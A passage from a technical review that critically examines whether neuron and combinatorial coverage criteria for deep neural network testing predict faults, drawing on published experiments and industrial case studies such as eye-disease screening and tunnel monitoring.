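Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that trying to increase neuron coverage makes it harder to generate an effective test set. Their evidence that it makes test inputs less natural is fairly strong, but the results for failures look more like no consistent relationship. Of the 56 correlations that could be calculated, 33 were negative and 23 positive, and many were close to zero. Two networks with the same basic design, differing mainly in depth, gave correlations of −0.23 and 0.76 under the same attack and threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation and don't claim neuron coverage is useless.

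The added term also interferes with the attack. On average, the attacks succeeded on 65% of images with $\lambda=0$, 53% with $\lambda=1$, and 35% with $\lambda=100{,}000$. Adding any second objective usually makes an optimiser do worse on the first, so part of the negative relationship may come from having a second objective rather than from coverage itself. The experiment still refutes the idea that raising neuron coverage is enough to find more failures.

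This probably does not carry over directly to combinations. The term pushes the neurons in a layer towards equal outputs, and a layer in which every neuron is always on has full neuron coverage but only the minimum 25% dense coverage for pairs. A method for raising pair coverage would have to create a mixture of on and off states. It could still interfere with an attack in the same way, and it could also produce unnatural images, since nothing steers the generator towards activation patterns that real photographs produce.

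### Coverage-driven against gradient-based tests

In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) asked whether a tester would do better to ignore coverage and search directly for wrong answers. They compared DeepHunter, a coverage-driven tool, with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack.

DeepHunter changes an image's brightness, contrast or sharpness, adds noise to it, or shifts, scales, shears or rotates it. It uses coverage to guide the search. PGD repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error, while keeping the total change to each pixel within a fixed limit. It does not use coverage. Both were applied to the same networks, which classified MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN images.

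DeepHunter, the coverage-driven method, was less effective at finding failures than gradient-based methods, even though it was allowed to change the images more. Yan and colleagues note that its limit on changes is larger because a rotation or a blur substantially alters many pixels. They compare the resulting images to inputs that violate a program's stated requirements, for which a failure proves little. They also found that effective adversarial examples do not necessarily raise coverage.

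This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use coverage to find as many adversarial examples as possible. It isn't very surprising, though, because PGD uses the gradient to increase the error directly, whereas DeepHunter has to find errors indirectly. The result doesn't show that DeepHunter would do equally well without the coverage feedback.

When Yan and colleagues retrained networks on either coverage-driven or PGD examples, the networks became more robust to the kind they were retrained on but not to the other. The two methods therefore seem to find different weaknesses. Coverage-driven examples, such as blurred or tilted images, are arguably closer to what a camera will produce than PGD's calculated noise.

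Yan and colleagues also tried raising the coverage of the training data by adding generated images chosen to increase it. They added 250 images at a time, up to 2,500, and retrained the network after each addition. They then correlated 12 coverage measures with 11 measures of how the networks responded to attacks, and all 132 correlations lay between −0.4 and 0.4. These weak correlations are evidence against the idea that more coverage steadily produces a better network. But several coverage measures were already above 98% at the start, and 2,500 images is only about 4% of the MNIST training set, so neither the coverage nor the network had much room to change.

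In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang and colleagues (2022) repeated the study and extended it to a larger network and higher-resolution images. They confirmed that gradient-based generation was more effective than coverage-driven generation.

Yang and colleagues also examined why retraining on gradient-based examples doesn't fix the failures that coverage-driven tools find. Yan and colleagues' explanation was that gradient-based attacks can only make changes for which a gradient exists, while coverage-driven tools can also use other transformations. When Yang and colleagues restricted the coverage-driven tools to changes with a gradient, the retrained networks still failed. This is evidence against that explanation, but it doesn't show that coverage is the reason, because the tools still differ from gradient-based attacks in how they search and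 how far they alter each image.

Some work on these measures is more positive. Yan (2020), a different researcher with the same surname, reports in a 2023 revision that structural and non-structural coverage complement each other.

These studies are several years old and mostly used small image classifiers, but the 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues still listed the question as open.

A fairly simple experiment could isolate the effect of combinatorial coverage. A generator would make a large pool of images by applying the same kinds of change, within the same limits, to one set of originals. One test set would keep only images that cover a new pair or triple, and another would be a random sample of equal size from the pool. If the first set revealed more distinct faults over many repetitions, the difference could be attributed to coverage. Neither the DeepCT nor the CIT4DNN evaluation includes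 this comparison.

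## Does a test set's coverage predict how many faults it reveals?

Many testers already have a test set and want to know whether it is good enough, preferably before they pay people to label it. Coverage could answer that question if test sets with higher coverage reliably revealed more faults. According to Byun and colleagues, studies of ordinary programs have found only weak support for this link.

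To check whether coverage predicts how many faults a test set reveals, researchers draw many test sets from a large pool of labelled inputs. They compute each set's coverage, count the faults it reveals, and usually compare the two with Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if a set with higher coverage always reveals more faults, −1 if it always reveals fewer, and near 0 if there is no tendency either way. The result depends heavily on whether the sets are all the same size and on how the researchers count faults.

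### Larger test sets score higher on everything

Adding an input to a test set never removes a covered cell or a revealed fault, so both numbers tend to grow with size. Suppose a criterion has 1,000 equally common cells, and a network has several faults that each affect one input in 2,000. Suppose also that the cells have nothing to do with the faults. Random test sets would then give these averages:

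| Inputs in the set | Coverage | Share of faults revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 39.4% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 91.8% |

A study that pooled these test sets would find a rank correlation close to 1 between coverage and faults revealed, but only because coverage here is a proxy for the number of inputs. To learn whether coverage helps predict faults beyond what size already predicts, one has to compare sets of equal size.

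### Clusters of mispredictions as faults

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, estimate a network's faults in three steps:

1. Run the network on its training and test images and collect the ones it gets wrong.
2. Describe each of these images with 512 numbers from VGG-16, a separate network trained on a large photo collection. Add the correct class and the class that the tested network chose.
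3. Compress these descriptions and group the images that lie close together. Discard images that belong to no dense group.

Each remaining cluster counts as one fault, and a test set reveals the fault if it contains at least one image from the cluster.

They checked the clusters by retraining two CIFAR-10 networks. For each of the ten largest clusters, they added 85% of its images to the training data and tested the retrained network on the other 15%. The original network had misclassified all of these images. After retraining, a 12-layer network got an average of 67% right in the same cluster and 28% right in the other clusters. So the images in a cluster seem to share a cause of failure that retraining can partly fix, although the improvement in other clusters suggests the causes overlap.

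This check covers only large clusters. A fault that affects a handful of unusual images may not form a dense group, in which case the method discards it as noise. A test set is most likely to miss faults of this kind.

Mutation scores are another way to judge a test set. Each mutant is a copy of the trained network with a deliberate change, such as shuffled weights. There are several ways to compute the score. Suppose a test set contains images of two 3s, a 5 and a 7, and the original network classifies them all correctly. One mutant gets the first 3 and the 5 wrong, and another gets all four images wrong.

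| Way of scoring | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of mutants that at least one image detects | 2 of 2, or 100% |
| Share of mutant and digit combinations detected | 5 of 20, or 25% |
| Average share of mutants that each image detects | 75% |

### TEASMA: predicting the share of faults revealed

*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison that includes a combination criterion. It compares four ways to predict a test set's fault detection rate, the share of a network's faults that the test set reveals, without labelling the test set. The four predictors are Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), which counts combinations of latent sections; the mutation score; and two kinds of surprise coverage. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into 1,000 intervals and reports the share that the tests hit. One kind measures surprise by distance from the neuron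 outputs seen in training, and the other by an estimate of likelihood.

TEASMA first clusters the network's mistakes on its training data. It then draws 300 random subsets of the training data at each of many sizes, until some reveal under 5% of the faults and others over 95%. A regression on these subsets gives a formula that predicts the fault detection rate from the coverage score. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues applied the formula to random subsets of the test data and compared the predictions with the actual rates.

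The first two columns of figures below are for IDC. The last three give each prediction's typical error (root mean square error) in percentage points.

| Network and images | Fit (R²) | Slope | Error, IDC | Error, distance-based surprise | Error, mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.99 | 1.45 | 20 | 21 | 12 |
| 8-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 1.53 | 23 | 24 | 11 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 25 | 26 | 12 |
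| LeNet-4, Fashion-MNIST | 0.98 | 1.48 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 0.99 | 1.10 | 6 | 16 | 5 |
| VGG16, SVHN | 0.90 | 1.52 | 23 | 16 | 7 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 1.45 | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| InceptionV3, ImageNet | 0.99 | 1.41 | 15 | 10 | 9 |

An R² close to 1 means that the actual rates lie near a straight line when plotted against the predictions, but the predictions can still be wrong. A slope above 1 means that they are too low. For MNIST, a predicted rate of 40% goes with an actual rate of about 58%. IDC's predictions were too low for all eight networks. The mutation score had the smallest average error, but it took about eight times as long to compute as IDC. Likelihood-based surprise coverage did much worse, with slopes above 8 for two networks.

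The same raw score could correspond to very different fault detection rates in different networks. A mutation score of 80% corresponded to a fault detection rate of about 20% for VGG16 on SVHN and 80% for LeNet-4 on Fashion-MNIST. For two of the networks, test sets that revealed nearly all the faults had distance-based surprise coverage below 40%. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues therefore advise against using a raw score as a direct measure of adequacy, and fit a separate formula for each network.

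### How much of this is just size?

On the training data, the rank correlation between IDC and the fault detection rate was at least 0.99 for every network. But Abbasishahkoo and colleagues pooled subsets of many sizes, and random subsets of the same size should have very similar IDC scores. If images were spread evenly over the 8,000 cells of each triple of latent variables, 1,000 random images would cover about 11.8% of the cells, and about 95% of such sets would cover between 11.6% and 11.9%. With 2,000 images, coverage would rise to 22.1%, so nearly all the variation in IDC would come from differences in subset size.

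The mutation scores provide some direct evidence of the same problem. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues computed them in all three ways. The share of combinations of a mutant and an image class (such as a digit) had rank correlations of at least 0.98 with the fault detection rate. The average over images, the only one of the three scores that does not tend to grow with the test set, had correlations below 0.1 for every network. Size may not explain the whole drop, because an average also ignores whether different images detect different mutants.

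None of TEASMA's four predictors uses the number of images alone to predict the fault detection rate, which would be a useful baseline. For random subsets, this baseline might do about as well as IDC. Coverage would be more useful for a test set that isn't a random sample, such as 10,000 frames from one short drive, where the number of images is misleading. TEASMA's subsets were all random samples, apart from some that balanced the classes, so the study doesn't test that case.

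### Why are the IDC predictions too low?

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues suggest that IDC predicts too low a rate because images the network classifies correctly also add coverage. A network usually makes fewer mistakes on its training data than on its test data, so the same coverage would correspond to fewer revealed faults in training. The results across networks don't fit this explanation very well. LeNet-5 on MNIST has 96% accuracy on both training and test data, but its slope is 1.45. On SVHN, its accuracy drops from 94% in training to 87% in testing, and its slope is only 1.10.

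Another likely cause is a change in the denominator. For the test data, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues count only faults that at least one test image can reveal. The MNIST network has 307 clusters, and at 96% accuracy it gets about 400 of the 10,000 test images wrong. If those 400 mistakes were spread randomly over the clusters, they would reach about 224. Dividing by 224 instead of 307 raises the actual rate by 37%, which would account for most of the slope of 1.45. The same change affects the mutation score, but its slope for this network is 1.21, so something else must also affect the slopes.

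This choice also means that a subset can reveal 100% of the counted faults and still miss faults that the full test data couldn't reveal. For example, if the test data contain no dim scenes, a fault that appears only in dim scenes isn't counted.

### What happens when size is fixed?

Aghababaeyan and colleagues held test set size constant by drawing 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and calculating a separate correlation for each size. They used unaltered images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Testing six pairs of network and dataset at five sizes gave 30 correlations per measure. The table shows how many were positive and statistically significant.

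| Measure | Significant positive correlations with faults |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
| Spread of image features (standard deviation) | 10 of 30 |
| Sections of each neuron's output range | 5 of 30 |
| Neurons that ever rank among the three most active in their layer | 4 of 30 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 of 30 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 of 30 |
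| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 of 30 |

In TEASMA, distance-based surprise coverage had rank correlations of at least 0.99 with the fault detection rate. It had no significant positive correlation here, although TEASMA used the same clustering method and several of the same datasets. The two studies differ in other ways, including the size of their largest test sets, but we would expect this result if test set size produced most of TEASMA's correlation.

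Coverage may still be related to faults despite the low counts. With 60 test sets, a correlation has to be at least about 0.25 to be significant, so a true correlation of 0.2 would be significant only about a third of the time. Random sets of equal size also contain much the same mix of images, so their coverage differs mostly by chance. Comparing them is therefore a weak test of whether a coverage criterion can detect a missing kind of image.

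Geometric diversity nevertheless passed every time. It uses VGG-16 to turn each image into a list of numbers, treats the lists as arrows, and measures the squared volume of the shape that the arrows span. For two arrows of length 1, the result is 0 if they point the same way, 0.25 if they are 30 degrees apart and 1 if they are at right angles. A set of near-copies therefore scores close to zero. The measure needs no access to the tested network, but it is always zero when a set has more images than independent features.

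The method may be circular because VGG-16 supplies the features for both the diversity score and the fault clusters. Test sets that are more diverse in those features might reach more clusters of any kind. To check this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered all the test images, including those the networks got right, and counted how many of these clusters each test set reached. They found no significant positive correlation between that count and the number of faults for two networks at four test set sizes. This makes the simplest form of circularity less likely, but estimating the faults with a different feature network would be a stronger check.

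The number of ordinary clusters a test set reaches is a form of coverage over learned features, with clusters in place of latent sections, and in this check it did not predict faults once test set size was fixed. Counting clusters doesn't involve small combinations of factors, so this isn't a test of IDC, but it gives some reason to doubt that IDC would have predicted faults well in the same experiment.

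The result also depends on counting clusters of mispredictions. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the share of images a network got wrong and either diversity or coverage. They consider this share misleading because many mispredictions have the same cause. Their reason is sensible, but the case for geometric diversity then depends on the clusters approximating faults well.

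They had planned to include importance-driven coverage, which counts combinations of clusters of neuron outputs, but left it out after its software produced errors on several of their networks. As a result, none of the measures in the table counts combinations.

### Latent combinations against random selection

Byun and colleagues did test a combination criterion at a fixed test set size. They compared the share of failures in the coverage-based selections described earlier, of up to 10,000 images, with the share in a random selection, rather than correlating scores across random sets. Coverage-based selection creates much larger differences in coverage than random sampling does. They trained three networks on each of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and dashboard images from Udacity.

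Their latent criterion used seven variables with five or six sections each, and counted full combinations of all seven. The finer version has 279,936 cells. For comparison, they also tried taking the images about which the network was least certain. For a classifier, they measured uncertainty by the entropy of its output probabilities,

$$-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c,$$

which is 0.69 if the network is evenly split between a 4 and a 9, and 0.06 if it is 99% sure of one of them. The table gives the share of failures, as a range over the three networks for each dataset.

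| Images | Random | Latent combinations (finer version) | Distance-based surprise (coarser version) | Least certain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11.0–11.5% | 7.1–7.7% | 20.7–26.6% | 31.0–41.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2–11.4%* | 11.2–11.6% | 10.9–17.8% | 24.5–43.3% |
| Driving | 16.0–17.4% | 40.0–65.0% | not tested | 55.7–78.3% |

*One network's printed value of 1.1% is probably a misprint, and the range leaves it out.

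Selecting tests by their coverage of latent combinations found fewer failures than random selection for digits, about the same number for CIFAR-10, and two to four times as many for driving. The driving images were taken in different circumstances from the training images, and Byun and colleagues think this favoured criteria based on novelty. Dashboard recordings also tend to contain long runs of similar frames, which would appear in a random selection but mostly not in a coverage-based one.

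The digit result is harder to explain. If the encoder placed many of the pool's corrupted digits in the same few cells, selection by the criterion would have left most of them out, and the networks probably misclassified corrupted digits most often.

The driving result is the best evidence here that covering combinations can help a test set of fixed size reveal more faults. But it comes from only one dataset, which is a weak basis for generalising, and it concerns selecting images from a pool that differs from the training data. Selecting the least certain images first also found more failures for all nine networks, and combining that method with any coverage criterion reduced the number of failures found.

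More failures did not necessarily mean more faults. For the MNIST LeNet, the images the network was least certain about included nearly four times as many failures as a random selection. But retraining on 1,000 images chosen that way gave 99.0% accuracy, the same as retraining on 1,000 random images. Byun and colleagues suspect that many of the failures came from the same fault.

Some of their other figures need caution. The CIFAR-10 LeNet has a test accuracy of only 69%, yet just 11.4% of its random selection were failures, about the same as for two much more accurate networks. After retraining, that LeNet had exactly 93.7% accuracy with all 24 selections. The comparison of structural criteria is also uneven. Selecting images by neuron coverage found failures quickly, but then no remaining images raised the coverage. Its failure shares are very low (0.1–2.1% for digits), apparently because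 the unused places in the selection were counted as passes.

### Measuring a whole layer's outputs

NeuraL Coverage (NLC), the layer-wise measure with no upper limit, is one response to the poor record of single-neuron criteria. Yuan, Pang and Wang define it in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. For a layer with m neurons whose outputs are $a_1,\dots,a_m$, it is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\mathrm{cov}(a_i,a_j)\right|,$$

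added up over the layers. The covariance of two neurons is positive if their outputs rise and fall together and negative if one rises as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance.

NLC measures something different from combination coverage. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two inputs produce the outputs (0, 0) and (2, 2). Both variances and the covariance are 1, so NLC is 1. The inputs cover two of the four on/off combinations. Adding inputs with outputs (0, 2) and (2, 0) completes the pair coverage, but the covariance falls to zero and the formula gives 0.5. NLC only changes when the formula gives a higher value, so it stays at 1.

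Yuan and colleagues did not correlate scores over many test sets. They built a few sets whose order they thought was obvious and checked whether each criterion ranked them correctly. For example, they compared the CIFAR-10 test images with noisy copies of only 100 of them. These are the gains over the training data for a ResNet50, with each neuron's range divided into 100 sections:

| Test set | Gain in neuron sections hit | Gain in NLC |
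|---|---|---|
| 10,000 different images | 8.5% | 1.03 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 27.0% | 0.05 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 28.4% | 0.47 |

NLC correctly gives the different images the highest score, while the older criterion gives it to the noisy copies. Yuan and colleagues conclude that older criteria respond to the number of inputs, but in this example the noise matters more, because ten times as many copies add very little to the older score. NLC rises about ninefold with the extra copies, so studies using it still need to control test set size.

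They also tested a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The real test reviews increased coverage of neuron sections by 1.9%, while an equal number of texts made by shuffling the words of 100 reviews increased it by 3.0%. The real reviews again scored much higher on NLC, at 1,280 compared with 11 for the shuffled texts.

Yuan and colleagues used adversarial examples to measure a test set's ability to reveal faults. Ordinary test images raised ResNet50's NLC score by 1.0, and adversarial examples from two attacks raised it more, as expected, by 2.4 and 22.9. But the increases differed almost tenfold even though both attacks fooled the network on more than 98% of images. The score seems to depend on how far an attack shifts the neurons' outputs as well as on whether the network's answer is wrong.

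They made those adversarial examples from the 50,000 training images and compared them with the 10,000 test images. When they ran the stronger attack on the test images instead, the gain fell from 22.9 to 8.6, still well above 1.0, so the difference in set size doesn't explain the whole result.

### One measure, four different results

All four studies included distance-based surprise coverage, which makes it useful for comparing their designs.

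| Study | What counts as a failure or fault | Inputs | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasishahkoo and colleagues | clusters of mispredictions | unaltered | varied | correlation of at least 0.99 |
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | clusters of mispredictions | unaltered | fixed | 0 of 30 correlations positive and significant |
| Byun and colleagues | mispredictions | ordinary and corrupted | capped | about twice as many failures as random selection for digits |
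| Yuan and colleagues | adversarial examples | altered | varied | higher scores for adversarial examples |

Byun and colleagues' result is consistent with the zero in the second row. According to Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, the distance-based measure gives more weight to inputs near the boundary between two classes, where networks make many mistakes. Selecting images by this measure could easily collect many mispredictions with only a few causes. Byun and colleagues also used the measure to choose their images, which changes a test set far more than chance variation between random sets does.

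The last row partly reflects a response to altered images in general, whether or not they cause mistakes. Yuan and colleagues applied an attack to 1,000 test images but kept the changes small enough that the network still gave the same answers. These images covered 463 new intervals of surprise for the ResNet50, while 10,000 ordinary test images covered 146. A tester who relied on the score would therefore prefer the altered images, even though the alterations caused no new mistakes.

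None of these four studies measured t-way coverage of neuron states, so they can't show whether DeepCT's dense or sparse coverage predicts faults. Ren and colleagues' 2026 comparison on language models also omitted DeepCT's criterion. The negative results for single neurons make a strong correlation between t-way coverage and faults seem unlikely, but pairs of neurons contain information that single neurons don't, so only a direct test could settle the question. It would need test sets of equal size that deliberately differ in variety, for example with some missing a class or a lighting condition. Guo and colleagues call for standard benchmarks because the evaluation methods in their survey varied so much.

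## What is known from networks in use?

The studies of faults and coverage all used collections of labelled inputs, but a network in use receives inputs that nobody collected. A buyer or regulator would like to know whether high coverage before release means fewer failures afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to record the coverage of many networks' test sets and then count the networks' failures in use.

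None of the studies described so far did this. Lanus and Freeman (2025) review their group's work on AI systems in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*. They say testers have used combinatorial methods mainly before deployment, and that monitoring after deployment is still only proposed. The nearest evidence comes from two industrial projects and from experiments that applied trained networks to images from a different place or with a different appearance.

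### A prototype for detecting eye disease

In 2019 and 2020, Sahu and colleagues applied the measures in nn-dependability-kit to a prototype built by Ubotica, a company in Dublin. The prototype checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Its data came from a public competition and contained 9,316 photographs with signs of the disease and 25,810 without.

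Ubotica started with InceptionV3, a large network already trained on everyday photographs, added two layers of 1,024 and 512 neurons, and trained the whole network on the eye photographs. The team measured coverage of the 512-neuron layer as training went on.

| Epoch | Neurons that changed state, diseased eyes | Pair coverage, diseased eyes | Pair coverage, healthy eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 36.1% | 36.4% |
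| 20 | 344 | 64.4% | 58.8% |
| 40 | 275 | 55.2% | 53.8% |
| 60 | 223 | 49.1% | 47.2% |
| 80 | 95 | 34.6% | 33.2% |
| 110 | 88 | 33.8% | 34.9% |

For diseased eyes at epoch 110, the paper reports a ratio of 0.596, but its counts of 176,847 out of 523,264 cells give 0.338. The neuron counts are calculated from the paper's single-neuron scores, where a neuron adds one to the total if it never changes and two if it does. At epoch 110 the total was 600 for 512 neurons, so 88 had changed.

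These 88 neurons explain nearly all of the final score of 33.8%. If 424 neurons never change, no set of photographs can hit more than 179,612 of the pair cells, and the photographs of diseased eyes hit 98.5% of those. The score was almost twice as high at epoch 20, presumably for the same photographs, so the drop came from the network. A tester who saw only the final score might instead conclude that the photographs lacked variety.

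Sahu and colleagues suggest that coverage rose as the network learned features of eyes and fell as it unlearned features of everyday photographs. They took the low final coverage as a sign that a smaller network would give much the same answers. The developers pruned the network by removing 2% of its channels at a time, choosing those whose outputs were most often zero, and trained it for ten epochs after each removal.

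| Share pruned | Accuracy, diseased eyes | Accuracy, healthy eyes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.0% | 83.0% | 77.0% |
| 22% | 60.2% | 84.5% | 78.1% |
| 38% | 64.0% | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| 56% | 57.9% | 84.4% | 77.5% |
| 74% | 59.1% | 83.2% | 76.9% |

The version with 74% removed took less than half as long to make a prediction, and its overall accuracy was only 0.1 points lower. But its accuracy on diseased eyes fell from 63.0% to 59.1%, so it would miss 39 more of every 1,000 patients with the disease. This drop has little effect on overall accuracy because most of the photographs show healthy eyes.

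The 77.0% overall accuracy reported for the original network is also doubtful. Another table in the paper covers 915 diseased and 2,568 healthy eyes. Weighting the accuracies on diseased and healthy eyes in those proportions reproduces the overall figure for all four pruned versions to within 0.1 points, but gives 77.7% for the original network. If 77.7% is correct, pruning lowered overall accuracy by about 0.9 points.

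The pruning is weak evidence that low coverage indicates redundancy. The developers chose which channels to remove by how often each was zero, which doesn't require counting combinations. They removed channels throughout the network, but the coverage score described only one layer. They also didn't prune a network with high coverage for comparison, and such a network might have shrunk just as well.

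### Familiar patterns and wrong answers

The eye-disease project also tried the toolbox's monitor, which warns when an image produces an on/off pattern that never occurred in training. This check is stricter than pair coverage because a new pattern can consist entirely of pairs that did occur in training.

Sahu and colleagues report results for 3,483 images, of which the network got 784 wrong:

| Where the image's pattern occurred in training | Images | Wrong answers |
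|---|---|---|
| Only in the class that the network chose | 3,334 | 720 |
| In both classes | 122 | 55 |
| Nowhere (the monitor gives a warning) | 27 | 9 |

The monitor gave a warning for 9 of the network's 784 mistakes, or about 1%. The network's average confidence on the 27 unfamiliar images was at least 92% in each group, which Sahu and colleagues reasonably take as a reason not to rely on confidence alone. But the network classified 18 of those images correctly. Most of its mistakes were on images whose patterns had occurred in training only for the class it wrongly chose.

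This kind of monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar situations, but few of these photographs should have been unfamiliar, because they probably came from the same collection as the training data. The monitor might do better with photographs from a different camera or a different group of patients. Still, the answers were not reliable even when the activation patterns were familiar, which weakens the hope that covering patterns in testing will rule out later failures.

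Adding noise to the photographs exposed a different weakness. Gaussian noise, which looks like grain, reduced the network's confidence by about 50% on diseased eyes and 10% on healthy ones. Salt-and-pepper noise, which adds black and white specks, reduced it by about 80% on healthy eyes and 5% on diseased ones. The developers suspect that grain hides small lesions and that specks look like lesions. A clinic with a poor camera could encounter either problem, and the coverage scores did not reveal them.

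### The road-tunnel detector

The other project got closer to real use. ISSD, a company in Ankara, built a system that monitors video from cameras in road tunnels and alerts operators to pedestrians and stationary vehicles. It uses YOLOv3, a standard network for detecting objects. ISSD compared the new system with its older one on 32 minutes of video in which every event had been counted by hand.

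| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicles detected, of 97 | 78 | 97 |
| Pedestrians detected, of 186 | 180 | 186 |
| False alarms, vehicles | 25 | 9 |
| False alarms, pedestrians | 32 | 18 |

The new system missed nothing and gave fewer than half as many false alarms. Sahu and colleagues also say it did better than the old system in a working tunnel, but they give no failure counts from everyday operation.

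Even with 509 images, pair coverage was 25.58%, barely above the 25% minimum. If low coverage reliably indicated hidden failures, we would expect this detector to perform badly.

A tunnel has nearly constant lighting and no weather away from its ends, so the network may need to handle only a few kinds of image. The score was also insensitive, because a small pedestrian hardly affects a channel's average over the whole image. The team measured coverage while studying YOLOv3 during development, so the figure may not describe the retrained model they finally selected. For these reasons, the result doesn't show that coverage is unimportant.

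The video is also only 32 minutes long. If its 283 events were independent and typical of the tunnel, detecting all of them would put the miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. But one pedestrian walking past a camera may account for several events, and one event every seven seconds seems far busier than an ordinary tunnel. A detector that does perfectly on clean video could also fail when an overheating camera produces noise. In tests, artificial noise reduced the standard network's confidence by 95% on average, and the best of the retrained models still lost at least 92% for every kind of noise.

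A year of perfect operation would not settle the question, because it covers only one tunnel and one coverage score. A detector with higher coverage might have done equally well there. A study would need many networks doing comparable jobs, with coverage measured in the same way and test sets of similar size, to separate the effect of coverage from other factors. It would also have to account for selection, since developers release networks that passed their tests and hold back or repair the others. Finally, the study could count only the failures that someone notices. An operator notices a false alarm in a tunnel at once, but a missed case of eye disease may go undetected for years.

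### Audi's use of nn-dependability-kit

Cheng and colleagues mention a more prominent application, a component Audi was developing for level-3 driving on motorways, where the car drives itself under certain conditions but a person must be ready to take over. In the abstract of their toolbox paper, they write that a proprietary version of nn-dependability-kit helped to improve the component's quality. In the body, they make the weaker claim that it helped to understand that quality.

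Neither version of the claim includes failure rates, coverage scores or a comparison with a component developed without the toolbox. Audi was also funding a research project at the authors' institute. The claim may well be true, but the toolbox includes formal verification, noise tests and a monitor as well as coverage, so even a documented improvement would not show which of them had helped.

### Moving a network from southern to northern California

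A network in use often fails because its surroundings differ from its training data. Researchers can imitate this by training a network on one dataset and testing it on another. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) did this with the Californian plane images mentioned earlier, training on about 22,000 from the south and testing on about 10,000 from the north.

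They described each image by 12 numbers, such as its average redness and how much its brightness varied, and divided each number into three ranges. Pairing each range with each possible correct answer (plane or no plane) gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 cells. The set difference of 12% comes from eight northern cells missing from the south, and the 2% comes from one southern cell missing from the north.

All eight cells missing from the south were for images that contain planes. Four are for low average red, green, blue or brightness, and the other four are for large variations in red, blue, hue or brightness. A dark image is usually low in all of the first four, so the eight cells may amount to little more than two missing kinds of image: dark images of planes and high-contrast images of planes. Developers can use this result to decide which images to collect, but the number of missing cells exaggerates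 the number of separate gaps.

The southern network was 93% accurate on the northern images, against a target of 97% or 98%. Lanus and Freeman report that accuracy did not drop for a network moved from north to south. So accuracy fell in the direction with the larger gap in combinations. The number of images can't explain this, because the south had more than twice as many. But the evidence is one pair of datasets, and a random guess would have picked the right direction half the time.

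Cody, Adams and colleagues then tried to repair the network by adding a few northern images to the southern training data. They added either images with five-way combinations missing from the southern data or the same number of images chosen at random, and tested the network on the remaining northern images.

| Northern images added | Accuracy, chosen for missing combinations | Accuracy, chosen at random |
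|---|---|---|
| 146 (combinations that include the answer) | 96% | 95% |
| 157 (all combinations) | 97% | 95% |

Adding about 150 images takes little effort and gained three or four points, although random images gave at least half of that gain. The extra one or two points from targeted selection are less certain than they look, because the two networks were tested on different images. Choosing images with missing combinations removed them from the test, and they were probably among the hardest. The randomly supplemented network still had to classify most of them.

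In the extreme case, this effect could explain the targeted network's whole advantage with 146 images. At 95% accuracy, the network with 146 random images made about 490 mistakes on the remaining 9,850 or so. If it got all 146 targeted images wrong, leaving them out would raise its accuracy to about 96.4%, matching the targeted network. For the 157 images, the same calculation gives about 96.5%, against 97% for the targeted network. The true effect is probably smaller. Testing both networks on one fixed set of northern images would have avoided the problem.

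### Do failures fall on the missing combinations?

For the rotated digits, Cody and colleagues separated the images that contain a missing combination from the rest. Their network had learned only from upright digits. An image in the table is "uncovered" if at least one of its six pairs of properties never occurs among upright digits. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Rotation | Covered images | Accuracy | Uncovered images | Accuracy | Share of all mistakes on covered images |
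|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% | 93% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% | 75% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% | 65% |

At every angle tested, the network did much worse on uncovered images, meaning those with a missing combination. Missing combinations were therefore a good guide to which images were difficult, but a poor guide to where most failures would occur, because most mistakes at each angle were on images with no missing combination.

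This is also hard to use as a warning system, because one of the four properties is the digit itself. Finding the missing combinations therefore requires the correct answer, which isn't available when a network is in use. Cody and colleagues tried a looser rule that a monitor could apply to a new image without its label. It marks a whole region of the autoencoder's latent space as uncovered if any image there has a missing combination. Under this rule, the difference in accuracy at 15° shrank from 15 points to 4. At 75° and 90°, the network was slightly more accurate on the uncovered images.

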